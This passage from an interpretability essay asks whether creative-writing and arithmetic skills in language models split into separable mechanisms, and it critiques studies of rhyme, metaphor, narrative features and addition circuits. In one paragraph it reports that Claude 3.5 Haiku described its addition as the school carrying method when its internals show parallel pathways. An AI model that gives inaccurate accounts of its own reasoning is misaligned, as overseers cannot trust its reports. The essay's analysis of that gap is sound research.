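In the second example, the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to ">" after the prompt "<u, v". Removing one important subcomponent lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. On the probability scale, the interaction term is 0.547 − 0.158 − 0.243 + 0.046 = 0.19, which is substantial. On the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), it is only about −0.03, so the two effects are almost exactly additive. This shows that parts found in this way can be separable on a suitable scale, though a single pair on a single prompt cannot show that subcomponents are generally independent.

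### Mechanisms that are always at work

In the first attention layer they studied closely, Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of subcomponents that make the model attend to recent tokens. One is important on 96.7% of tokens and the other on 99.8%, and their effect is spread over several attention heads. Trott looked for the same behaviour by scoring heads individually, which is a good way to find the strongest head but would miss a mechanism that several heads share.

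The subcomponent that is active on 96.7% of tokens also works with a different partner, which is important on 16% of tokens. Together they direct attention to earlier punctuation, brackets and line breaks. The researchers could distinguish the two behaviours partly because the partners are active on different tokens.

Such contrasts are central to the method. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, and they say that one that did could not be broken down into separate functional units. In their account, parameters that the model repeatedly uses together may belong to the same mechanism. So if two mechanisms were both important on every token, the training objective would do little to favour one way of dividing them over another.

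Much of what goes into prose may be like this. At nearly every word of a story, the model has to keep the grammar correct, maintain a style and remember who is who. Varied training data should help with some of it, because only some texts are ironic or written in verse, so subcomponents for irony or metre would matter in those texts and not in others. But nearly every text needs grammar and reference, so the method might leave the machinery for them fused or split it arbitrarily. Predicting a pronoun after three words or closing a bracket does not test this. A better test would be to train a small model on stories in which style and reference vary independently, then see whether the decomposition separates them.

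### Labels and a behaviour to explain

Defenders of named sub-skills can object that these methods only postpone the naming, since someone still has to say what a feature, a group of examples or a subcomponent does. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that some of their groups may have no description that a person would understand. Labels can also be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled addition features from sample texts, they mistook a feature that responds to adding a 6 and a 9 for one that represents any sum ending in 5. They discovered such mistakes because they could check the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Researchers can't check a feature for melancholy this way, because nobody can list every melancholy poem.

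Lindsey and colleagues reply that a researcher who starts with a list of skills can test only the mechanisms that somebody has thought of, and that thinking of the right one may be the hardest part, especially as models become more capable. They say they found mechanisms in their graphs that they would not have guessed, though they call this a subjective judgement and did not write down their guesses beforehand. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so the measurements could show that a label was wrong. When the method works, they can usually understand the mechanism in outline in one or two hours. They still regard approaches that begin with a hypothesis as complementary, since simpler tools such as probes can test an idea once somebody has it.

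This answers the objection about labels well, because an experiment can expose a wrong label. Experiments still cannot reveal a mechanism that nobody has looked for. The reply is weaker on the choice of behaviour, because each of these explanations still starts from an output the researcher selected. A researcher asking why a line of verse is good or bad has no single token to trace from.

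## Choosing measurable targets in creative writing

Researchers need some property of a model's output to explain, whether they name the model's parts in advance or look for them inside it. That property is hard to choose in creative writing, which makes creative writing the hardest test of separability, the premise that researchers can score each sub-skill alone. A model's score on "9 + 3 =" doesn't depend on how well it writes dialogue, but its score for metaphor might depend on almost everything else it does, because a reader has to make sense of a line before deciding whether it is metaphorical.

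### What makes a target usable

An ideal behavioural target would meet six criteria:

1. The score doesn't depend on taste, so two people who apply it to the same text get the same result.
2. Researchers can build a minimal pair for it.
3. They know where in the text the model makes the choice, and therefore which activations to examine.
4. They can work out how often the property would appear by chance.
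5. The model also shows the property in ordinary writing, outside a test designed to elicit it.
6. Readers care about it.

Rhyme meets most of these criteria well. A researcher can use a pronouncing dictionary to check whether "key" rhymes with "me", and the relevant choice is the last word of the line. To find the chance rate, the researcher can shuffle the second lines of a hundred couplets and count how many of the new pairs rhyme. Models also tend to rhyme when asked simply for a poem. Rhyme is less closely linked to what readers value, since many good poems don't rhyme and a forced rhyme can spoil a line.

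Other targets meet some of the criteria but not others. Readers care a lot whether an ending is moving, but they disagree about which endings are. Everyone can agree on the number of commas in a story, but almost no reader cares about it. Suspense also matters to readers, but it builds over pages, so it can't be traced to a single word in the model's output.

Minimal pairs can also be unlike ordinary writing. To change one thing and keep the rest fixed, a researcher usually has to write the text leading up to the choice, and may end up with a sentence that no story would contain. The small change may also hide interactions, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues found when they compared patching results on similar and dissimilar prompts.

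To test separability, a study of any of the six also needs a score for at least one other quality, which the intervention should not change. Suppose that ablating a component halves the number of rhymes in a model's poems. If the lines also stop making sense, the component may have little to do with rhyme in particular.

### Nine candidates

The table gives one possible score and contrast for each of nine targets. None of the scores is the only reasonable choice.

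| Target | Possible score | Contrast | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme | Share of couplets whose last words rhyme in a pronouncing dictionary | First line ends "hid the key" or "the key she hid" | Whether the rhyme is forced; deliberate near-rhymes |
| Metre | Share of syllables whose stress fits the pattern | A regular first line, or the same words in an order that breaks the rhythm | Variation that a poet intends |
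| Consistency of characters and objects | Share of later mentions that agree with earlier facts | Ana keeps the key, or Ana loses it | Narrators who contradict themselves on purpose |
| Metaphor | Share of phrases that trained annotators mark as metaphorical | "The wit is dry" or "The skin is dry" | Whether the metaphor is fresh or apt |
| Point of view | Share of sentences that contain only what the viewpoint character could know | The same opening with "I" or "she" | Shifts of viewpoint that work |
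| Narrative structure | Whether an obstacle makes a character change plans | The same premise with or without the obstacle | Whether anyone wants to read on |
| Authorial style | How often a classifier picks the right author | The same scene in the style of two authors | The difference between style and copying |
| Humour | For puns, whether both meanings fit the sentence | "I bought a boat because it was for sail" or "for sale" | Whether the joke is funny |
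| Originality | Share of outputs that are acceptable, new and different from one another | The same model trained with or without a set of similar stories | Whether the new idea is interesting |

Rhyme and consistency come closest to meeting the criteria. Metre is also promising, but many one-syllable words can be stressed or unstressed, so ordinary prose will pass as metrical under a lenient scoring rule. The chance baseline therefore matters more for metre than for rhyme.

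A narrower version of a difficult target can be much easier to study. Puns, for example, are easier to locate in a text than humour in general because each depends on a particular word. Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, tested how well language models detect puns, using texts with puns and altered versions without them. One set had 632 puns, each turned into a non-pun by changing a single word. Another had 128 new puns and freer rewrites of them.

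A small classifier trained on a well-known pun collection scored 92.5% on held-out puns from that collection, but only 65.7% on the one-word edits and 64.0% on the new puns. The score was F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are puns with the share of puns that get flagged. Half of the texts in each new set were puns, so if F1 was calculated for puns, as is usual, calling every text a pun would have scored about 67%. The classifier had apparently learned familiar patterns such as "Old … never die", and the closely matched pairs exposed this. The best large model, GPT-4o, did better, but its score also fell, from 93.0% to 83.3% on the one-word edits and 86.9% on the new puns. These tests cover only recognising puns, so they don't show how a model writes one, and Zangari and Marcuzzo did not look at the models' internal activations.

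Narrative structure is easier to locate if the model writes a plan first. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 public-domain books to write a detailed plan and then the chapters. A researcher could change one obstacle in the plan and see how the chapter changes. But the text often departs from the plan. The average score for following the chapter plan fell from 73.1% in the first chapter to 50.8% in the last one evaluated. While writing a chapter, the model directed roughly half of its attention to earlier material, including the plan. This shows that the model had access to the plan, but not which parts of it affected the story.

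### When the score is too narrow

Recent studies have looked inside models for the sources of creative writing, rather than only scoring it. Studies of style, story features, metaphor and narrative have found activations that carry information about these properties, and have changed outputs by steering or ablation. None has explained the mechanism, that is, which parts of the model use this information and how they produce the text.

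A score that distinguishes two texts may not measure their quality. *Atomic Literary Styling* compared GPT-2 Medium's activations on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with its activations on an imitation by GPT-4. In the last eight layers, 83% of the neurons differed significantly between the two texts, so it means little that any one neuron distinguishes them. The texts presumably differ in vocabulary, punctuation and subject matter as well as in quality, and a neuron could respond to any of these.

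The study then set 50 of the most discriminating neurons in one layer to zero, and the model's "literary style" score rose from 0.793 to 0.997. That score combined only the share of short words, sentence length and the number of commas, so the reported improvement in literary quality means that the model's text fit this formula better. Amplifying neurons that responded more strongly to Melville's prose also increased all three measures, so removing and strengthening supposedly literary neurons could both count as an improvement.

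The rest of the evidence is also thin. Removing one neuron lowered the score by 13.4%, removing two made almost no difference and removing fifty raised it by 25.7%. The study used only three prompts, all related to *Bartleby*, and reports no comparison with randomly chosen neurons. It also gives the largest effect size as 1.4 in the text and 3.12 in the tables. In one printed example, the unmodified model's output follows Melville's own next sentence almost word for word, so a good measure of his style should have left little room for improvement. The study decodes a difference between two texts and shows that ablation can change some surface statistics, but it provides little evidence about literary style.

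Zierstek and colleagues used a more precise score, which compares the logits of two possible next words, such as "conflict" and "peace", at particular points in a text. To find features to test, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network for finding features, on their book-writing model. A language model suggested 1,632 labels for recurring patterns in 3,600 generated samples, and the researchers looked for features that matched these labels. They tested each candidate with the score and kept six features or groups of features.

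The strongest feature was one for high-stakes conflict. Removing it lowered the logit of the expected word relative to its alternative by an average of 0.847 across 24 passages, and the effect was in the expected direction in 79% of them. The preference for "conflict" over "peace" changed by 1.42, but the preference for "threat" over "home" changed by only 0.21.

Some of the other effects were close to zero. Removing a feature for secrets and uncanny clues had an average effect of 0.018, and the effect was in the expected direction in only 44% of 32 passages. The largest group of features, for paragraphs that explain how a story develops, had an average effect of 0.016, in the expected direction in 53% of 216 passages. A feature with no consistent effect would show the expected direction about half the time. The five-stage procedure for finding and testing features does not put random features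 through the same tests, so the smaller positive effects are also hard to judge.

These contrasts meet the criteria of an objective score and a known location, but a preference for the word "conflict" is a poor measure of conflict in a story. When Ana throws the key into the Seine, the reader can sense trouble without reading the word. The experiments show that a few features affect word choice in dramatic passages. A study of how the model builds conflict would have to track a character's goal, the obstacle to it and the consequences.

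### Changing how a model reads metaphor

Test sentences can be matched more closely for metaphor than for style. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) asked models to label the sentences in pairs such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry" as "literal" or "metaphoric". They tested seven instruction-tuned models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Activation patching showed that the label depended on activations at the word that differed, the last token of the prompt and, less predictably, the full stop after the sentence.

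The researchers then looked for a direction that represents metaphor. They averaged the activations at the full stop separately for metaphorical and literal sentences and took the difference. Adding or subtracting this difference corrected between 54% and 88% of the labels that a model had got wrong. They also used distributed alignment search, which learns a small set of directions that should change the answer when only they are swapped. This method corrected between 45% and 91% of the wrong labels.

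Simple abstractness is unlikely to explain what the direction represents. In the adjective sentences, the metaphors tend to describe abstract things, such as a welcome or an idea, and the literal sentences describe coffee or sunlight, so a direction calculated from them could represent abstractness. But Li and colleagues also had noun sentences such as "The breeze is ice", where the metaphor uses a concrete noun. In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction calculated from the noun sentences worked at least as well on the adjective sentences as one calculated from the adjective sentences themselves. When the researchers pushed literal sentences towards "metaphoric", the normalised effects were 0.67 and 0.47 respectively. The direction could still represent something else that the two kinds of metaphor share, such as an unusual pairing of words.

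The study also includes a generation task, in which the model reads a sentence such as "The pavement was icy" and explains what the adjective means. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B described "icy" as "extremely cold and slippery". With steering towards metaphor, it wrote "extremely cold and unfriendly", which is wrong for a pavement. Steering changed how the model interpreted an adjective it was given, but the model did not write a metaphor of its own.

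Even on this task, steering was less reliable than for labels, and the researchers had to make the push five times stronger. Adding the average difference turned 26% to 52% of literal explanations into metaphorical ones, but steering in the other direction succeeded only 3% to 28% of the time. The researchers compared steered outputs with unsteered ones but did not test a random push of the same strength, which would have shown how often any large disturbance has this effect.

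Li and colleagues suggest that the direction may be partly specific to the labelling task and that generation may involve another mechanism. They deliberately left out natural settings such as poems. Their experiments are good evidence that models represent whether a short sentence is metaphorical, and that this representation affects the label. The experiments don't show how a model combines "wit" and "dry" to get the metaphorical meaning, or whether it uses the same direction when it chooses a metaphor in a story.

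### Narrative and its three dimensions

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* comes closest to studying free creative writing, because it measures whole generated texts. The study scores narrativity as the average of three ratings from 1 to 5: agency (characters who experience and respond to events), event sequencing (a clear order of events) and world building (a setting the reader can imagine). The researchers looked for attention heads, neurons and features in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B whose activity rose with these ratings across 13,530 short texts rated by a language model. They then checked the selected components on 394 separate texts with human ratings.

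Llama had 1,211 such features, about 0.1% of the total. Ablating them hurt prediction much more on highly narrative texts than on others. The correlation between narrativity and the increase in loss was 0.84, compared with 0.04 for random feature sets of the same size. The effect was much weaker for attention heads, with a correlation of 0.27 in Llama and essentially none in GPT-2 Small.

To test writing, the researchers used 450 pairs of prompts such as "Write a story about a teacher" and "Write an explanation about a teacher". Without ablation, Llama's stories scored 4.05 for agency and its explanations scored 1.78. Ablating the 1,211 features lowered the stories' ratings by 1.53 for agency, 1.20 for event sequencing and 1.03 for world building. Ablating random features lowered the same ratings by only 0.06, 0.11 and 0.05.

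This is strong evidence that the selected features as a group affect how narrative the output is. The random control is weaker than it looks, because most features of this kind are inactive on any given text, so removing a random set may remove very little. A better control would use features that are equally active but unrelated to narrative. Removing the selected features did not harm performance on science questions as much, which suggests that general damage is not the whole explanation. Some of the selected features may also respond to surface patterns that are common in stories. For example, one of the features most strongly correlated with narrativity in Gemma was automatically described as "punctuation and sentence endings".

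The study also provides a direct test of separability. Its researchers assigned each feature to the dimension it correlated with most and ablated the three groups one at a time. The changes in Llama's stories were:

| Ablated features | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Event sequencing | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| World building | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

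If the dimensions were separable, each group of features would mainly affect its own rating. The agency features did affect agency most, but they also lowered event sequencing more than the event features did. The world-building features had no special effect on world building. When the researchers ablated the agency features and asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama instead wrote a guide that began "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience". All three ratings fall when the model stops telling a story.

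The researchers could rate the three dimensions separately but not change them separately. The way they grouped features may explain this, since many features correlated with more than one dimension. The dimensions may also depend on one another, because a sequence of events is hardly a story without someone to experience it. In either case, a fall in the event score alone would not show that an ablation had removed a skill for ordering events. The study identifies sets of components that have a causal effect, but not the connections between them, so it does not provide a circuit for narrative.

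### Replacing taste with counting

Researchers can replace real creative writing with a task that needs similar abilities but is easy to score. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* for two kinds of creativity, which they call combinational and exploratory. Combinational creativity finds new connections between familiar things, as in the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Exploratory creativity constructs new patterns that obey certain rules, as a writer does when designing a puzzle or a plot.

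Their simplest task is sibling discovery. The model learns from triples that contain two "children" followed by the "parent" they share, and then has to produce new triples. In the joke, "spies" and "shoes" are the children and "sneakers" is the parent. The model never sees the full list of connections and has to learn them from the examples. In a harder version, it has to find triangles, which are sets of three items all connected to one another.

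The exploratory tasks use lists of connections in scrambled order. A list is correct if its connections can be rearranged into a circle or, in another version, a line. Two lists with different names but the same arrangement count as duplicates, much as two stories might share a plot and differ only in the characters' names.

All four tasks use the same score:

score = (number of different outputs that are coherent and not in the training data) / (total number of outputs).

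Suppose the parents are cities and the children are places in them. The training data include "Seine, Louvre, Paris", and a model produces these eight triples:

| Output | Result |
|---|---|
| Seine, Louvre, Paris | In the training data |
| Seine, Louvre, Paris | In the training data |
| Louvre, Sorbonne, Paris | Counts |
| Louvre, Sorbonne, Paris | Duplicate |
| Thames, Soho, London | Counts |
| Seine, Thames, Paris | Incoherent |
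| Seine, Sorbonne, Paris | Counts |
| Thames, Tower Bridge, London | Counts |

Four of the eight count, so the score is 0.5. A model that produced four different new triples and four incoherent ones would score the same, so reporting each kind of failure separately is useful. The score also depends on the number of samples. If there were 1,000 acceptable new answers and a model drew from them uniformly at random 1,000 times, repeats would lower its score to about 0.63.

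Nagarajan and colleagues used the score to compare two training methods. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict each token from the correct preceding ones, while the alternative trains it to predict several tokens at once without seeing those correct tokens. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the alternative raised the score almost fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks. In most cases, the model trained the ordinary way lost points mainly by repeating its training data.

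They attribute this to word order. The natural way to make a sibling triple is to choose the parent first, but the parent comes last in the triple. During ordinary training, the model is given both children before it predicts the parent, so it can look up the parent they share and never has to learn to plan. It then has to learn which children go together pair by pair. With 100 parents of 50 children each, there are 5,000 parent-child connections but about 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

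A model that plans should represent the parent before it writes the first child, and mechanistic researchers can test whether it does. The same question arises for rhyme, where the last word of a line may influence the words before it. But Nagarajan and colleagues compared outputs and did not look for such a representation, so their account of planning is an inference from the scores.

Another of their results could make the choice easier to locate. They put a meaningless random string before each training example and gave the model new strings during testing. For reasons they do not fully understand, the model then produced varied answers even when it always chose the most likely token. Because this variation comes from the prompt rather than from random sampling, a researcher could patch activations between runs with different strings to find where the model settles on an answer.

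The abstraction leaves out most of what people value in creative work. Every coherent triple counts as equally good, even though one such as "Thames, Soho, London" is not a joke. Novelty here means a new combination of the same type as the training examples, whereas a writer may change what counts as an acceptable answer. The tasks also require far less memory and text than a story does. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the skills as necessary for creativity but far from sufficient.

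They also say that a model that fails a minimal task is guaranteed to fail more complex ones. That seems too strong, because a model might fail to learn an artificial graph and still write good wordplay by another route. They also tried the alternative training method on news summaries, a more realistic but less open-ended task. At a given level of quality, the method made larger GPT-2 models' summaries slightly more varied on one dataset, but not consistently on the other.

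### Scoring many possible outputs

Researchers studying real creative writing must also account for many acceptable outputs. When the choice is a single word, they may not need to generate any text. For a rhyme with "key", they can add up the probabilities of "me", "sea", "free" and every other rhyming word at the end of the line, then compare the total with the probability of everything else. However, unlike a difference between two logits, the logarithm of this total doesn't divide neatly into contributions from separate components.

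For properties of longer passages, researchers have to generate many samples and measure how often the property appears. Suppose they produce *n* texts with a component intact and *n* with it ablated, and the property appears in shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>0</sub> of them. The standard error of the difference is

√[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/*n* + *p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/*n*].

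If the share of stories with a consistent point of view falls from 60% to 50% after ablation, the standard error of the difference is 7 percentage points with 100 stories in each condition, so the drop could easily be due to chance. With 400 stories in each, the standard error is 3.5 points and the result is fairly convincing.

Testing separability requires more texts than measuring a single effect. The interaction term compares four conditions rather than two, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large for the same number of texts in each. Measuring it with the same precision takes twice as many texts per condition and four times as many overall. Studies that generate a handful of stories can therefore miss large interactions.

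Different changes to individual stories can also produce the same average. Llama's average agency score fell by 1.53 after the narrative ablation, about two thirds of the difference between its ordinary stories and its explanations. Every story might have become somewhat less narrative, or about two thirds of them might have turned into explanations. The two possibilities would suggest different roles for the ablated features, so the full distribution of scores is more informative than the average.

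Some mechanistic methods work better than others on sampled text. A researcher can ablate or steer a component at every token, whatever the model writes, but patching is much harder once two texts diverge. This is probably one reason why the studies of longer outputs have found causal effects but no circuits.

### Who judges the samples

Large samples usually need automatic scoring. The narrative study used two language models as judges, and their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.83 or higher. But the humans rated existing texts. An ablated model may produce strange or repetitive prose, and a judge that is accurate on ordinary stories could score a general decline in quality as a loss of narrative.

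The metaphor study checked its judge on steered and unsteered output, though on a small scale. One of the researchers labelled 100 explanations from a single model and agreed with the judge on 79% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.60, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 48% of the items. The judge was informative but often wrong, and it was also one of the seven models in the study. Labels from several people who didn't know which outputs had been steered would be better evidence.

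Zierstek and colleagues reject language models as judges of creative writing because they think the models can't reliably distinguish good writing from bad. They replace overall quality with seven narrower questions about a first chapter, such as whether a mystery stays open and whether the reader can tell whose viewpoint a passage represents. A language model extracts the relevant information, and fixed rules determine whether the chapter passes. This limits the model's influence on the score but doesn't remove it, because the rules are applied to what the model extracts.

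Zierstek and colleagues' own model kept a mystery open in 32.2% of chapters, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each did so in less than 8%. Opus did better at controlling viewpoint. Zierstek and colleagues work for the company that built the book-writing model, and they chose the questions, so an independent test would be more persuasive. They justify the questions with narrative theory, which is a reasonable starting point. But a chapter can leave a mystery open because the writer handled it skilfully or forgot about it.

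Human readers are better at judging whether a story is good, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Researchers can reduce the disagreement by asking a narrower question. Readers will usually agree more on "Who is telling this part of the story?" than on "Is this well written?" That agreement makes viewpoint the easiest quality of the story to study, but not the most important.

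The same pressure affects the choice of every target in the table. Methods that compare two tokens work best for properties that appear in one word, and automatic judges work best for properties that a short instruction can define. If researchers keep only the targets that give clear results, separable sub-skills will seem more common in writing than they are.

Before any mechanistic work, it would help to check whether the target affects which poems readers prefer. Researchers could take a hundred of a model's poems and have an editor change only the target, for example by breaking the rhymes while keeping the meaning and metre as close as possible. Readers who don't know the purpose would choose between the two versions. If they have no preference, the target may still be useful for studying how the model works, but understanding it would do little to explain why the poems succeed. If they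 prefer the original only when the lines also make sense, the value of rhyme depends on sense, and a score for rhyme alone would not capture that.

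## Whether one skill name picks out one mechanism

A good score shows that a model can do something, but not how it does it. The unity premise, that one skill name picks out one mechanism, should be most likely to hold for arithmetic and factual recall, because they are the two most studied sub-skills and researchers can check every answer.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Children learn to add 36 and 59 by adding the last digits, writing down 5 and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku instead uses two pathways in parallel. One estimates the answer. Features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for sums near 92. The other pathway works out only the last digit. Features for adding a number that ends in 9 activate a feature for adding a 6 and a 9, which activates features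 for sums that end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the model's answer.

Lindsey and colleagues call the features in the middle of each pathway lookup table features because they work like entries in an addition table. The model needs a step of this kind because a feature adds up its inputs and becomes active only if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature took both numbers as direct inputs and was active for every pair that makes 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, so at least one of them would also pass the threshold, and the feature would be active for a sum of 4 or 6. Detecting particular combinations first avoids this problem.

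Interventions support the division into pathways. When researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit.

The model's account of its method was wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. A researcher who based a list of sub-skills on that answer would have looked for a carrying mechanism, but the graph shows no sign of one.

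The two pathways are parts of one mechanism, like the stations on Cummins's assembly line, because neither can produce 95 alone. "Addition" would name more than one mechanism if the model had separate mechanisms that could each do the whole sum, or if it used different methods for different pairs of numbers.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether models calculate with a general algorithm or remember the answers. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). They used problems that added, subtracted, multiplied or divided two numbers, and for each model kept only the problems it answered correctly.

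In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network compute the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four arithmetic operations. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those MLP layers were enough for it to work.

Most of these neurons follow simple rules. On "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron activates because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons activate when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a particular remainder after division by some number. Each rule adds a little support for the right answer, 158, and together they make it the most likely one. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it somewhere between an algorithm and memorisation.

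The researchers counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped sufficiently with the problems the rule covers. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy fell less on other problems. The researchers defined the rules themselves after looking at patterns of activity, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

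Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were not important for any of the others, so "arithmetic" is too broad a name for one mechanism. It is less clear whether "addition" names one mechanism, because different sums activate different rules but the model combines the rules in the same way each time. The answer depends on whether one counts the shared procedure or the hundreds of rules.

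The bag of heuristics also resembles what the quanta hypothesis calls a polygenic prediction, since many small pieces contribute to one answer. In Pythia-6.9B, the bag developed gradually over training. The individual heuristics could still be discrete pieces that each appeared suddenly, because the researchers compared checkpoints 10,000 training steps apart.

### Numbers on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The activations for a number *a* were close to

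*h*(*a*) = *C* [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …],

where *T* takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100, and *C* is a matrix that the researchers fitted to the model. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a dial that goes round once every *T* units. The first term, *a* itself, stretches the circles into a helix.

On such dials, a model can add two numbers by adding their angles. On the ten-unit dial, 36 points to 6 and 59 points to 9, and their sum points to 5. On the hundred-unit dial, their sum points to 95. The hundred-unit dial would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. They are 36 degrees apart on the ten-unit dial, so using both protects the answer against small errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this method the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier research on small networks.

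In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers being added to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 mainly turn it into an answer.

Activation patching showed that the model uses the helix. The researchers copied the activations for the first number in one sum into a run with a different first number. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the original sum's answer by 8.34. Copying only the helix approximation raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard compression method with the same number of dimensions and 3.09 for a polynomial. The helix did worse than the compression method on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it probably doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

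The main gap is in the middle of the algorithm. To combine two angles, a network could use the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the inputs and outputs of this crucial step but could not isolate the calculation itself in the model. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they accept that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods that a model uses together.

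### Whether the accounts conflict

The heuristics and the helix largely describe the same process at different levels. Both studies cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and both locate the main calculation in MLP layers at the last position. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is active at 5, 15, 25 and so on, which is a wave with a period of ten. A neuron that responds to a range of answers looks like one peak of a slower wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs to 4,587 GPT-J neurons with waves of this kind, and the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the neurons' real values. Claude's two pathways, one for the sum's size and one for its last digit, also fit this description, as slow and fast waves respectively.

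Nikankin and colleagues, unlike Kantamneni and Tegmark, think the model has no single algorithm, and they describe earlier evidence of such waves as only part of the mechanism. One of their rules responds when the two numbers are identical, that is, when their difference is zero. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula has terms for each number and for their sum, but none for their difference, so it would miss a rule like this.

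To help decide between them, researchers could replace the helix for one sum with the helix for another while the model is calculating, then look at the neurons in later layers. If there is a single algorithm, nearly all the neurons that support an answer should switch to the new sum. If many still support the old one, they must get their information some other way.

Other models may add differently. Llama 3 treats every number up to 999 as a single token, whereas Gemma-2-9B reads each digit separately and has to combine them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained only on addition, the way numbers were split into tokens determined whether wave-like representations emerged. When an answer took several tokens, the model had to solve subproblems that produce circular representations. When it took only one, several strategies worked, and the representation depended on the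 optimiser. So even if one model has a single mechanism for addition, the same name may refer to a different mechanism in another model.

### Addition outside arithmetic problems

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in ordinary documents. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, at an observation that began at minute 6. Earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45.

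The feature was also active in journal citations. One citation was to volume 36 of *Polymer*, a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. The year of volume 36 is therefore 1959 + 36 = 1995, which involves the same two-digit sum as the arithmetic prompt. Five features recognisable from the simple sums took part in the calculation, together with features for the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the feature had evidently helped to produce the year.

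A sum can also be one step in a longer calculation. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. By default, the features for 4 + 5 push the model to output 9. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the features for 4 + 5 also activate features that use 9 to work out 27. The role of the model's addition component thus depends on the context.

These examples support the transfer premise, but only as existence proofs. Lindsey and colleagues found them by looking at texts in which the feature was active, so the examples don't show how often the model adds in some other way. They also don't explain how the model recognises that a sum is needed and finds the numbers to add, which it has to do before the addition features can help. The researchers describe this as a challenge for future work. In the couplet, a mechanism that explained only how the model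 adds 9 and 3 would not explain how it understood that "three days on" calls for addition.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested reuse more systematically. The researchers gave three Llama 3 models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the same calculations as plain sums, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons by importance in each format, using Nikankin and colleagues' method. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less as the researchers included less important neurons. The shared neurons also tended to follow the same kinds of rule in every format.

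The models sometimes solved a problem in one format but failed it in another. Naganna and colleagues copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

The copying experiment is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. The successful run had already worked out the answer, and the researchers copied neurons from the part of the model that writes it. This could correct the output even if the model normally solved word problems by another route. The overlap between the rankings is better evidence for a shared mechanism, but only for the final stage. When testing the shared circuit, the researchers left the attention heads and the earlier layers intact, so the model could still read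 a word problem differently from a plain sum. They also cite earlier work in which a set of attention connections sufficient for simple sums failed on word problems and code.

Reuse may extend further still. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

### Several contributions to one fact

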